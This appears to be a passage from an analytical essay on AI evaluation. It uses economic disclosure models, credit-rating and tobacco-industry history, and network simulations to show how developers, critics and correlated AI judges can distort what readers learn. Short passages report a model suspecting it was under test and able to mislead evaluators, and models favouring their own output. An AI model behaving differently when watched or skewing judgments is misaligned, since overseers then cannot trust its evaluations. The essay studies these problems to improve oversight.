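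Evaluators' biases can still cancel if they differ, because b is then the average of their separate biases. If half the evaluators lean 4 points low and half lean 4 points high, b is zero. If seven of ten lean 4 points low and three lean 4 points high, the average is 1.6 points low. Miriam Solomon's argument about balanced biases relies on this arithmetic. Well-funded developers can upset the balance by paying for more evaluations than their critics can.

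A reader could also subtract a bias of known size, but measuring a bias requires cases where somebody already knows the right answer, such as a model with a planted weakness.

Some biases affect nearly everyone who tests AI. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Both practices can make a model look more useful than it is, and averaging fifty benchmarks will not remove any exaggeration they share. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the AI Security Institute found that one unreleased model suspected it was being tested. Such a model can mislead all its evaluators.

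### Diversity and ability

Averaging works for estimating a quantity, and majority voting works for a yes-or-no question on which everyone has some evidence. Neither works well for finding faults, where one success should outweigh many failures. Suppose that Heron has a flaw and that each of five evaluators has an independent 30% chance of finding it. At least three of them must find it to form a majority, so a reader who follows the majority will learn of the flaw only 16% of the time. A reader who accepts any flaw that one evaluator can demonstrate will learn of it 83% of the time.

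Evaluators who all search the same way lose most of this advantage. In 2004 the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page made the stronger claim that a diverse group can outperform a group of the most able individuals.

They supported it with a simulation of 2,000 points arranged in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver had its own set of three step lengths between 1 and 12. It moved ahead by one of these steps whenever that led to a higher value, and stopped when none did. Its ability was the average value it reached across all starting points. Team members took turns, each starting where the last had stopped. Teams of ten randomly chosen solvers reached values about 2 higher, on average, than teams of the ten best. The best solvers tended to have similar step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places.

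Hong and Page also proved that a random group of solvers from a population will outperform an equally large group of the best individuals from a pool drawn from that population, if the pool is large enough. The theorem assumes that solvers never make a solution worse, that no single solver always finds the best solution, and that some solver in the population can improve any solution that isn't the best. It also requires a few more technical conditions.

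In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the theorem is false as stated, because it can fail when two solutions have the same value. An extra assumption repairs it, but she argued that the repaired theorem is close to trivial. A large enough random group is bound to include, for each sticking point, someone who can get past it, so the group always finds the best solution. The pool of solvers is also so large that the "best" group consists entirely of copies of the single ablest one. These copies all use the same method and get stuck in the same places, so the group is not what most people mean by a team of experts.

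Thompson also argued that the random teams in the simulation succeeded because of randomness, not diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer defended the diversity explanation in 2019. That year, Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues found that the simulation's result depends on how random the landscape is. On smoother landscapes, where a good method for one part of the problem tends to work elsewhere, the best solvers can outperform the random teams.

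Thompson's criticism seems right about the theorem, and it rules out any general law that diversity beats ability. It does not refute the more modest point that people with different methods get stuck in different places. But that helps evaluators only if two other features of the model also hold for them. First, the solvers all recognise an improvement when they see one. Evaluators can do this with a working attack, but often not with a vaguer claim. Second, each solver knows where the last one stopped. Evaluators who work under separate confidentiality agreements do not know this, so each may spend its five days on attacks the others have already tried.

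### Shared errors among AI judges

Evaluators often use a language model to grade another model's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. Some take the majority verdict of several AI judges, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Researchers can give these judges thousands of questions with known answers and measure how often they are wrong on the same questions, which is seldom possible with human evaluators.

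Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against about 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more mistakes. Mistakes also coincided more often the more accurate the two models were, even if different companies had built them on different designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models with a measure that corrects for agreement due to accuracy alone, but they don't know why it happens.

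Correlated errors reduce a panel's effective sample size, which is the number of independent judges it is worth. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent judges. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, but the real panel reached 72%. Its unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Keeping only the best judge from each company did not help, and neither did asking the judges to reason step by step, which made their errors slightly more alike.

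The task may partly explain this. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so a judge who read a pair differently from most people was marked wrong. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

Newer models do not seem to have solved the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026) asked AI judges which of two responses was better. Ten judges, made from five small models with two styles of prompt each, were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three much stronger judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues also warn against relying on the average correlation alone,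 because if only a small group of judges shares a weakness, the average can fall while the majority becomes less reliable.

A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. The error rates in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* imply that the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 72% for the panel. But the panel did not clearly beat the best judge, who scored 71.8%, and on two other sets of questions the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%. But in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data for online shops, 21 judge configurations, together worth about 2.6 independent votes, outperformed every individual judge. Whether to use a panel therefore depends partly on whether one can identify the best judge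 in advance, which again requires questions with known answers.

The Colombian test also shows how much knowledge a vote can discard. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. It was hard to identify that model among the others, which mostly agreed on the same wrong answer.

Hossain and colleagues' results also bear on the dispute about diversity and ability. Adding five weaker judges to six strong ones doubled the panel's effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8, because the weaker judges made different mistakes. On a general set of questions, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, but the three strongest judges alone were right 93.3% of the time. On a set about safety, where the strong judges had little advantage, the mixed panel did better, by 71.3% to 68.0%.

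Besides making correlated errors, AI judges have biases that all point the same way. Kim and colleagues found that a judge tends to overrate models that are less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake. It underrates more accurate models because it gives no credit for right answers that it believes are wrong.

Many rankings try to prevent favouritism by never letting a model grade itself. Goel and colleagues tested whether this is enough, using nine judges and 39 models. They found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for how accurate those models were. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Meta model as 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which need no judge, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Meta model 51%.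 A developer could benefit from this bias without influencing anyone, if an evaluator happened to choose a judge that resembled its model.

The bias may also favour AI work over human work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and people graded the results by hand. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, yet the models preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch found this discrepancy because its graders do the same work themselves. If the models also favour output from other models that resemble them, as Goel and colleagues' results suggest they might, a panel of AI judges could agree that a model had matched human experts when it had not.

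## Economic models of rival parties who report in their own interest

The people who decide which tests to run and which results to publish often want a particular answer, and taking a vote or an average of evaluators' reports does not account for this. Economists have modelled such decisions since the 1980s, mostly for sellers, litigants and rating agencies. Their models help to show when a reader can learn the truth from people who would rather hide it.

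### One interested party and a sceptical reader

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional wisdom that competition among interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their disclosure game, a party may withhold evidence but cannot forge it. They found that a sceptical, well-informed reader may not need competition.

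Suppose Larkfield has a report that scores Heron's safety from 0 to 100, and that readers initially consider every score equally likely. Larkfield wants readers to think as well of Heron as possible.

1. If Larkfield stayed silent whatever the score, readers would take silence to mean an average score of 50.
2. Larkfield would then gain by publishing any score above 50.
3. Readers who realise this will take silence to mean a score below 50, or 25 on average.
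4. Larkfield would then gain by publishing any score above 25, so silence comes to mean a score below 25, and so on.

Economists call this process unravelling. It stops only when readers take silence to mean the worst possible score. A sceptical reader can skip the intermediate steps and assume the worst about anything Larkfield withholds, so Larkfield has no reason to withhold a score above zero. The reader can treat vague claims the same way. If Larkfield says only that Heron scored "at least 60", the reader assumes 60.

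This works only if the reader knows that the report exists. If some developers never ran the test, and readers can't tell them from developers that hid a result, then developers with poor scores can pass as untested by staying silent. If half of all developers have no score, even readers who reason perfectly will take silence to mean a score of about 41, and any developer with a lower score will keep quiet. If only one developer in ten has no score, the cut-off is still 24.

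The reader also has to know what is missing. A customer who has never heard that AI systems can recognise a test won't notice that a report omits whether Heron did. Some readers also draw no conclusion from silence. If they still assume that a silent developer scored 50, every developer with a lower score can stay silent, and these readers will overrate them by 25 points on average. Such difficulties may help explain why real sellers often stay silent, which Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, treat as one of the main theoretical questions about disclosure.

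### When rivals can replace scepticism

Competition does not necessarily help a reader who is uninformed or trusting. Suppose Larkfield and nine other developers all know that their systems behave better under test than in ordinary use. They compete fiercely for customers, but none wants customers to worry about this, so none mentions it, and the reader learns no more about it from ten developers than from one.

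The reader's task is easier when some party wants the truth known, whatever it is. Suppose a trusting reader thinks Heron scores 50, and both Larkfield and a hostile critic have the test report. Larkfield will publish it if the true score is 70, and the critic will publish it if the score is 30. Either way, the reader learns the score without having to interpret silence or even know beforehand that anyone ran the test. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that sufficiently opposed interests can reduce or even eliminate the reader's need for prior knowledge and sophistication.

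Their result depends on both sides having the evidence. If Larkfield alone has the report, it will correct readers who think too badly of Heron but not those who think too well of it. Hostile critics cannot correct the second group without the evidence. For example, the critic would have published the embedded evaluator's doubt about the hurried patch but never saw it.

The models discussed so far assume that the evidence already exists. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, model parties who choose which tests to run. They show that competition can reduce what readers learn, using an example of two companies that each sell a drug. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given consumer. Half of the consumers always buy whichever drug seems better, and the other half buy the one that seems better only if it is more likely than not to work. Each company can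 either reveal whether its own drug works for each consumer or reveal nothing.

If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25% of consumers. If only one reveals, it sells to 20% and the other sells to 40%. If both reveal, each sells to 34%. Each company therefore does better by staying silent whatever the other does, and consumers learn nothing. If the two formed a cartel, they would reveal everything. The result also changes if each company can test its rival's drug, because each will then expose the other's failures.

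Developers are in the first situation before release, when each can test only its own system, and closer to the second once their products are on sale.

Gentzkow and Kamenica also give the general condition under which competition can't make readers worse informed than collusion would, whatever the parties want. The condition, which they call "Blackwell-connected", is that whatever the others reveal, each party can add just enough to reach any more informative outcome that all of them could achieve together. To see why this is sufficient, suppose colluding parties would reveal more than competing ones. At least one party must prefer the fuller disclosure, or they would not have colluded on it. Under the condition, that party could bring it about alone, so it would already have done so while competing.

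The condition fails when each party can do only a limited amount of testing. In another of their examples, a company that sells genetically modified food loses customers when people are unsure whether the food is safe, while its competitor gains slightly. If the company can do unlimited research, it settles the question by itself. If it can't, it does all the research it can, the competitor does none, and consumers learn less than they would if the two had colluded. A university group that can afford only a few thousand queries to Heron faces a similar limit, as does a commissioned evaluator with five days.

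Where the condition holds and everyone can run the same tests, the outlook for open criticism is good. Gentzkow and Kamenica show that adding parties, or making their interests more opposed, can't make the least informative equilibrium less informative. If their interests are completely opposed, the parties reveal everything that can be known.

These models explicitly assume that the parties run tests at no cost, that the results automatically become public, and that nobody can drown out the others with useless messages. The last assumption is especially doubtful for AI. If a developer publishes all fifty of its benchmark scores on launch day, a customer with half an hour to read them may never reach the one that matters. The models also assume that all parties act at once. If the parties take turns, each may withhold something it would like people to know, for fear of what the others would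 reveal in reply.

Competition over speed can do harm too. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two news outlets that can each report quickly from public information or take time to investigate. Investigating reveals how good an outlet's reporters are, because weak reporters take longer, while reporting quickly hides it. Unless the outlets care enough about informing the public, both publish quickly and readers learn less. An embargo makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Evaluators who rush to publish a verdict on the day an AI system is released may be in much the same position.

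### When one side can afford more evidence

*Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) presents an idealised model of litigation in which each side pays to produce evidence and presents only what helps its case. The jury starts out prejudiced and treats the evidence as a random sample. It still reaches the decision that full information would support, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

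A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose that Heron would fail a fraction q of all possible tests. A critic pays c per test and publishes only failures, while Larkfield pays d per test and publishes only passes. On average, the critic must run 1/q tests to find a failure, so each failure costs c/q, and each of Larkfield's passes costs d/(1 − q). If they publish F failures and G passes, a naive reader will conclude that Heron fails a fraction F/(F + G) of tests.

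Suppose also that changing the reader's estimate is worth the same amount, S, to each side. Each side keeps testing until another useful result would cost more than it is worth:

- for the critic, S × G/(F + G)² = c/q
- for Larkfield, S × F/(F + G)² = d/(1 − q)

Dividing the second equation by the first gives F/G = qd/((1 − q)c). If tests cost both sides the same, this equals q/(1 − q), and the reader's estimate is exactly q. The two sides' selective reporting cancels out because the side favoured by the truth spends less to find useful evidence. Prejudice cancels out similarly because the side it hurts has more to gain from further evidence.

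With unequal costs, the reader's estimate becomes qd/(qd + (1 − q)c). Suppose Heron would fail 30% of tests, and each test costs the critic four times as much as it costs Larkfield, perhaps because Larkfield owns the computers. The reader will then estimate that Heron fails about 10%. Unequal stakes have the same effect, so the estimate is also about 10% if tests cost both sides the same but Larkfield gains four times as much from a given change in the reader's opinion. A reader who knew the ratio could correct for it, but outsiders rarely know what developers spend on testing or what a good reputation is worth to them.

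The bias is smaller if the reader considers only the best evidence from each side. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare a court that relies on each party's most favourable evidence with an idealised neutral investigator who takes the average of a sample. They find that neither is always better. Suppose test results follow a normal distribution and a reader takes the midpoint between the critic's most damaging result and Larkfield's most flattering one. If both sides run five tests, the midpoint is right on average. If Larkfield runs 20 and the critic five, the midpoint is about 0.35 standard deviations too favourable to Heron. If Larkfield runs 100, the error is about 0.67. Each further test shifts the midpoint by less, so in this case a critic with a modest budget can limit the bias.

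*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason to hesitate before relying on neutral evaluators instead of interested ones. It considers someone who must pay others to look for evidence, cannot observe how hard they work, and can base their pay only on the final decision. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, two advocates with opposed interests are then preferable to one unbiased investigator, because they either find more or cost less. Evidence for a change and evidence against it tend to cancel out, leaving things as they were. A lone investigator whose reward depends on a change therefore has little reason to look for evidence against it after finding evidence for it. Advocates avoid this problem because they never have to look for evidence against their own case.

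This argument supports paying someone to attack an AI developer's safety claims, since the developer already pays people to defend them. The argument is weaker for government institutes, whose staff earn the same salary whatever they conclude and may care about the answer for its own sake.

Another remedy would be to limit what the richer side can spend. *Leveling Down Legal Resources* argues that, even on the assumptions of people who favour such limits, verdicts may be more accurate when rich and poor parties keep their unequal resources. The objection seems reasonable for AI, because many of a developer's tests find real faults that it then fixes, so a cap on testing could make its products worse. Giving critics more money or cheaper access would narrow the gap without that drawback.

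More evaluators may not help if publishing is expensive, for example because a lawyer has to check every sentence. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* finds that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, each party may reveal less because it expects the others to reveal more. Adding parties can then leave the reader worse off.

### Disputes about what the evidence means

Parties with the same evidence can still interpret it differently, as Larkfield and the institute might with a red team's nine hours. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models a court that must choose between two interpretations, one from each side. If the court can always tell which is more likely, both sides will propose the most likely interpretation, because anyone who exaggerated would lose to an opponent who exaggerated slightly less.

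Real courts make mistakes, so both sides exaggerate to some extent. A more extreme interpretation is less likely to win, but it brings a larger reward if it does. Froeb and colleagues find that the resulting decisions tend to favour the side whose interpretation is more extreme and less likely. The bias disappears as the court becomes better at judging or the evidence accumulates. To show how imprecise human judgement is, they cite the statistician I. J. Good, who thought that people can barely notice a change in odds from 1:1 to 5:4.

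This is discouraging for a new kind of AI system, because there is little evidence about it and few readers can tell a good argument from a bad one. It applies to critics as much as to developers. A newsletter writer who calls Heron a catastrophe may sway readers more than one who calls it somewhat worse than its competitors, even if the second description is more accurate.

### How two rating agencies can be worse than one

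In the models so far, the interested parties speak for themselves. Developers also pay outsiders to evaluate them, as bond issuers pay agencies to rate their bonds. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models this arrangement.

An issuer offers an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. Only bad investments default, and not all of them do. A rating agency receives a signal about whether the investment is good or bad, and the signal's *precision* is the probability that it is correct. The agency sets a *fee* and shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer pays the fee only if it chooses to publish the rating, which it never does when the rating is bad.

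*Trusting* investors believe any rating they see and keep their original opinion if they see none. *Sophisticated* investors understand everyone's incentives. If an agency gives a good rating despite a bad signal and the investment later defaults, investors discover that the agency misreported its signal and ignore it from then on. The profit the agency loses as a result is its *reputation cost*.

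A credit rating agency that receives a bad signal about an investment compares the fee for a good rating with the chance of exposure multiplied by the reputation cost. Suppose the signal's precision is 80% and bad investments default 25% of the time, so a bad signal is followed by a default 20% of the time. If the agency's reputation is worth $10 million, a false rating costs it $2 million on average, and it will lie for any fee above that. Issuers will pay more for a good rating when more investors are trusting, because the rating is worth more to them. Bolton and colleagues expect more inflated ratings during booms, when investors check less and defaults are rarer. Greater precision has mixed effects, because it makes a good rating more valuable but also makes a lie more likely to be exposed.

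Bolton and colleagues find that if agencies report honestly and enough investors are trusting, two agencies are worse than one, even though two could give investors twice as much information. The problem arises when the agencies disagree. If their signals are equally precise, they cancel out, so investors should think no better of the investment than they did at first. But the issuer publishes only the good rating. Trusting investors then buy too much, and the issuer may set a price so high that sophisticated investors buy nothing. If each agency's signal is right 80% of the time, a bad investment has a 20% chance of a good rating from one honest agency and a 36% chance of at least one good rating from two.

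The result has exceptions, because two honest agencies are better than one that inflates its ratings, and competition might conceivably make agencies honest. But in a two-period version of the model, where an agency's reputation is worth the profits it can earn later, two agencies are honest under the same conditions as one, so one is always at least as good. Becker and Milbourn's finding that ratings became less accurate as a third agency grew is consistent with this.

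Bolton and colleagues also show that the problem arises because issuers can choose which ratings to buy and publish. If they had to buy and publish ratings from both agencies, two agencies would be better than one, because investors would see all the information.

Each of the two distortions needs its own remedy. An agency inflates a rating because it earns the fee only if the rating is favourable. In 2008 the three main agencies agreed with Andrew Cuomo, New York's attorney general, that issuers would pay for the initial analysis in advance. In the model, an agency that has already been paid gains nothing by inflating the rating, but in reality it may still hope for the issuer's next contract.

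An issuer that pays upfront fees can still hide an honest but unfavourable rating and publish a better one. Mandatory disclosure prevents this by making public every rating the issuer pays for. But disclosure alone would leave agencies free to please their clients with inflated ratings. Together, the two rules produce the best outcome that the agencies' precision allows.

Even then, issuers could sound out agencies informally before ordering a rating, leaving nothing to disclose. Upfront fees also remove a reason to work hard. If accuracy takes effort that nobody can observe, an agency that already has its fee will do as little as possible, and its ratings will be no better than chance. Bolton and colleagues therefore want regulators to oversee the agencies' methods as well. Disclosure rules for AI evaluations would have the same problems.

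### How shopping turns honest reports into a false picture

Evaluator shopping can mislead readers even if every evaluator is honest and independent. Suppose a system is unsafe, and each evaluator has a 20% chance of wrongly passing it. The developer hires five evaluators and publishes only a favourable report. The chance that all five correctly fail the system is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the developer has a 67% chance of getting at least one favourable report. If it has to publish all five reports, the majority will be wrong only if at least three evaluators pass the system, which happens about 6% of the time.

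| Evaluators hired | Developer gets at least one favourable report | Majority is wrong, if all reports are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 6% |
| 11 | 91% | 1% |

Hiring more evaluators makes the collective judgement more accurate when all reports are public, but less accurate when the developer can choose which report to publish. Independent errors help in the first case, but they also help a developer shopping for a favourable report. If five evaluators all used the same questions and made exactly the same mistakes, the developer would be no better off hiring five than one.

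Sophisticated readers can allow for developers shopping around for a favourable report, but they then learn less from each favourable report they see. Suppose that half of all systems are unsafe, and that honest evaluators pass 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. If a developer hired one evaluator and got a favourable report, there is an 18% chance that its system is unsafe. If it hired five and published only a favourable report, the chance is about 40%. Readers who know that some developers shop around will therefore put less trust in a good result from a developer that hired only one evaluator, unless it can prove that it didn't shop around.

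A public register of commissions would help a great deal, even without the reports. Suppose readers see one favourable report and learn from the register that the developer hired five evaluators. They can infer that the other four reports were unfavourable, since the developer would otherwise have published them, and the chance that the system is unsafe rises above 99%. This is unravelling again, and the register still would not help readers who take the one report at face value.

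Critics can also be selective, choosing among test results rather than among evaluators. If 5% of a safe system's answers look dangerous but aren't, a critic who asks 20 questions has a 64% chance of getting at least one such answer. The critic can then publish that answer in a newsletter and leave out the rest.

### What readers can verify about AI tests

The disclosure game assumes that nobody can forge evidence. If people can lie freely, competition may make things worse. *Trust me* (2022) describes an experiment in which sellers with low-quality products lied more when they had to compete, including sellers who found lying costly and were prone to guilt. Buyers did not adjust enough, and their beliefs and purchases were much the same as when sellers faced no competition.

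Some AI test results come close to meeting the assumption. Any customer can try a prompt that a critic has published, though only until the developer changes the system. Outsiders can also rerun a public benchmark if they know the exact version and settings. But only people given access by the developer can repeat a test on an unreleased system, and only the evaluator can repeat a test that uses private questions, so readers have to trust whoever reports the result.

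A genuine result can also mislead. Milgrom and Roberts's sceptical reader learns the truth because the report measures what the reader cares about. If Heron's training data had included the test questions, Larkfield could publish an authentic score of 95 and withhold no results, but the score would overstate Heron's ability. A developer might not know that this had happened, and then neither scepticism nor a disclosure rule would reveal it.

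Bolton and colleagues do allow rating agencies to lie in their model, and rely on later defaults to expose them. Defaults are public, and investors usually learn of them within a few years. An evaluator who wrongly approves Heron's safeguards against biological weapons may never be exposed, because perhaps nobody will try to misuse Heron, or nobody will trace the attempt to it. If the chance of exposure is 1%, the risk of losing a reputation worth $10 million deters an evaluator from lying only when the fee for doing so is below $100,000.

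An evaluator that finds no way past the safeguards can make that result easier to check by publishing everything it tried, so that others can see what it missed. For a test about biological weapons, however, the list would also help attackers avoid methods that failed.

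## Simulated research communities with a wealthy funder

The economic models mostly describe one round of reporting to one reader. Evaluators also learn from each other over many rounds of testing, and they train the people who later replace them. Philosophers of science have simulated research communities that work this way, in which a wealthy company wants a particular answer. In these simulations the company can mislead the public, and sometimes the researchers as well, even though every researcher is honest.

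### How researchers learn from one another

The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published the basic model in 1998, and *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) applied it to science. Researchers choose between an old treatment, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each researcher tests whichever treatment currently looks better to them, then sees their own results and those of their contacts. They update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by the probability of these results if it is better, divided by their probability if it is worse.

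In Zollman's example, four researchers think the chance that the new treatment is better is 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Only the last two test it. The new treatment is better, but both get a discouraging result, which has a 40% probability if the treatment is better and 60% if it is worse. Everyone sees both results and multiplies their odds by two thirds for each one. The most optimistic researcher falls from 66% to 46%, so nobody tests the new treatment again. Since work on the old treatment provides no evidence about the new one, the mistake is permanent. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the optimist had seen only her own result, she would have fallen only to about 56% and kept testing.

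Zollman ran simulations in which researchers either heard from everyone or were arranged in a ring and heard only from their two neighbours. Researchers in the ring reached the truth more often, because a run of unlucky results could not discourage all of them at once, but they took much longer.

This counts against open criticism only in a narrow range of cases. Zollman's new treatment worked 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, varied these numbers. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage over the fully connected group was under two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and it was gone at 52.5%. Larger communities also gained little from the ring. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group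 was right in 99.12% of runs and needed 20 rounds on average, while the ring was always right but needed 1,977. Rosenstock and colleagues point out better ways to prevent hasty agreement, such as demanding more data or having some researchers keep testing the unpopular option.

Few users of an AI system could wait a hundred times longer for an extra 0.88 percentage points of reliability. Zollman's result also does little to justify confidentiality agreements between developers and evaluators, because every result in his ring still reaches two colleagues, while a confidential finding may reach none.

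### Passing on only the convenient results

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the most widely read publication in the world, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". A year later, after a study had shown that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, the heads of six American tobacco companies agreed to use science to dispute the evidence against their product. Their new research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised the research favouring tobacco and questioned the rest. The committee also funded its own research. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway call this the "tobacco strategy".

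It is hard to tell from historical records how much the strategy mattered, because smoking was popular and the companies also gave money to politicians. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) therefore adds policy makers and a propagandist to Zollman's model. The policy makers do no research, listen to some of the scientists, and start out doubtful about the better treatment. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and passes on to the policy makers only those that make the better treatment look worse. The propagandist does not invent results or influence the scientists.

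Weatherall and colleagues simulated communities of 4 to 50 scientists, with tests of 1 to 1,000 trials and success rates of 51% to 70% for the better treatment. In many of these settings, the scientists became more than 99% sure of the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite.

A calculation for one setting shows how this happens. Suppose there are 20 scientists, each runs ten trials a round, and the treatment works 55% of the time. Policy makers know only that the rate is either 55% or 45%. Under Bayes' rule, each success raises the odds that the rate is 55% by the same factor by which each failure lowers them, so the effect of the results on those odds depends only on the number of successes minus the number of failures.

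1. An average test has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, so each scientist whom a policy maker listens to adds 1 to the count per round.
2. By chance, 26% of tests have more failures than successes. In these, failures outnumber successes by about 3 on average.
3. Twenty scientists produce about five such tests a round, so the propagandist subtracts about 16.
4. A policy maker who listens to ten scientists gains 10, loses 16, and drifts towards the wrong answer.

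She would have to listen to at least 16 of the 20 to drift towards the right one.

More scientists can make this worse. If there were only ten scientists and the policy maker listened to all of them, she would gain 10 and lose 8 each round, and slowly learn the truth. Ten more scientists whom she has no time to listen to would not increase her gains, but would double the propagandist's supply of unlucky results. Part of the damage comes from hearing the same result twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. If she ignored duplicates, the propagandist would need 23 scientists instead of 13 to mislead her. Weatherall and colleagues also found that removing double counting made the propagandist weaker but not harmless.

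Larger tests are a better defence. The share of tests that point the wrong way falls from 26% with ten trials to 13% with 100, and to less than 0.1% with 1,000. If a community can run only a fixed number of trials, the public is better off when a few scientists run large tests than when many run small ones.

The public's interest can also conflict with the scientists' over how quickly a debate should end. A slow debate may help scientists avoid a hasty mistake, as Zollman found. But if the propagandist is persuading the public, each further round gives them more misleading results to share.

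### Running many small studies

In the second version of their model, Weatherall and colleagues gave the propagandist a research budget. The propagandist runs the same kind of tests as everyone else but publishes only those in which the better treatment does badly.

They found that the propagandist should always split the budget into the smallest possible studies. Suppose it pays for 1,000 trials of a treatment that works 55% of the time. A single study of all 1,000 would almost certainly show that the treatment works, leaving the propagandist with nothing to publish. If it instead ran 1,000 studies of one trial each, about 450 would be failures. The propagandist could publish only those, and policy makers would see no successes. The table gives the average outcome for these and two intermediate cases.

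| Number of studies | Trials in each | Studies worth publishing | Failures minus successes in published studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 450 | 450 |
| 100 | 10 | 26 | 79 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.3 | 8 |
| 1 | 1,000 | almost none | almost 0 |

In the most extreme case, it would take about 4,500 honestly reported trials to cancel out the propagandist's 1,000.

When a critic posts screenshots of a chatbot's bad answers one at a time, or a developer posts one impressive demonstration after another, each post is a study with a single trial. It is like a drug trial with one patient, which few people would take seriously.

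Additional scientists always help against this kind of propagandist. It relies on its own budget rather than on other people's results that mislead by chance, so new scientists add honest results without giving it anything to use. Whether a larger community of evaluators would protect the public therefore depends on how the interested party operates. More evaluators would dilute a developer's own selective studies, but they would also give its marketing department more genuine results to quote.

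### Balanced reporting and selective trust

Journalists can unintentionally help a propagandist by giving both sides equal coverage. From 1949 to 1987, American regulators required broadcasters to cover controversial subjects in a balanced way, and the tobacco industry used the rule to demand airtime. Weatherall and colleagues simulated policy makers whose only source was a journalist who reported one result for each side every round. The policy makers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had picked two results at random, and balance never made them more accurate.

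With ten trials and a 55% success rate, two random results add 2 to the count on average, but one favourable and one unfavourable result together add only about 0.5, because the journalist has left out the fact that favourable results are more common. A news story that quotes one evaluator who passed an AI system and one who failed it has the same defect if nine other evaluators also passed it.

Holman and Bruner, in *The problem of intransigently biased agents* (2015), studied a permanently biased participant who shares data with the scientists themselves, and found that this participant stops an honest community from ever settling on the truth. One of their two remedies lets researchers choose whom to trust, and readers might protect themselves the same way.

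But people can choose badly whose evidence to trust. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) simulates honest researchers who give less weight to evidence from colleagues with very different beliefs. These communities could split permanently into two camps and were typically less accurate when they did. The paper compares them to doctors who disagree about chronic Lyme disease, who mostly seem to want the same thing for their patients but distrust each other's studies. Developers and their critics could easily end up in the same position, since each side can dismiss the other's evidence as self-interested and will sometimes be right.

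Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, found that wanting to act like one's colleagues also generally makes a community less accurate.

### The heart drugs that suppressed the wrong thing

A company can also shape research by choosing whom to fund. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) takes its main example from cardiology. In the 1970s, many doctors believed that drugs which suppressed irregular heartbeats would save heart patients' lives. Bernard Lown, a Harvard professor who had proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could make the problem worse, and his group judged them by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle were more enthusiastic, and measured whether the drugs made heartbeats regular. Their method took days or weeks, whereas a study of survival took years and cost far more.

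Drug companies funded the enthusiasts. When manufacturers organised a conference on how regulators should assess the drugs, they arranged for Morganroth to chair it. When Winkle later found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers whose methods suited the companies published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. By the mid-1980s, even researchers without industry money were using heartbeat suppression as their measure.

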